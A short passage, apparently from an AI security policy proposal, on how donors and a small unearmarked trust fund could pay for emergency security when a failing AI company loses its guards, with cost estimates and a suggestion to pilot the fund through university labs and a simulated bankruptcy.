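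Donors could hold most of the money themselves and choose their own projects. Emergency work needs a small trust fund without earmarks, because a failing company's guards may leave before a donor finishes its yearly bidding round. Tens of millions of dollars a year would probably be enough at first. This is a guess, but the American testing centre, with its own high-security computing and a much wider job, would cost no more than $155 million a year to run.

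IAPS recommends that the US government and industry test advanced security on a small scale to learn whether it is practical and what it costs. The fund could start the same way, with a few university laboratories and one simulated bankruptcy, before its members commit to anything larger.
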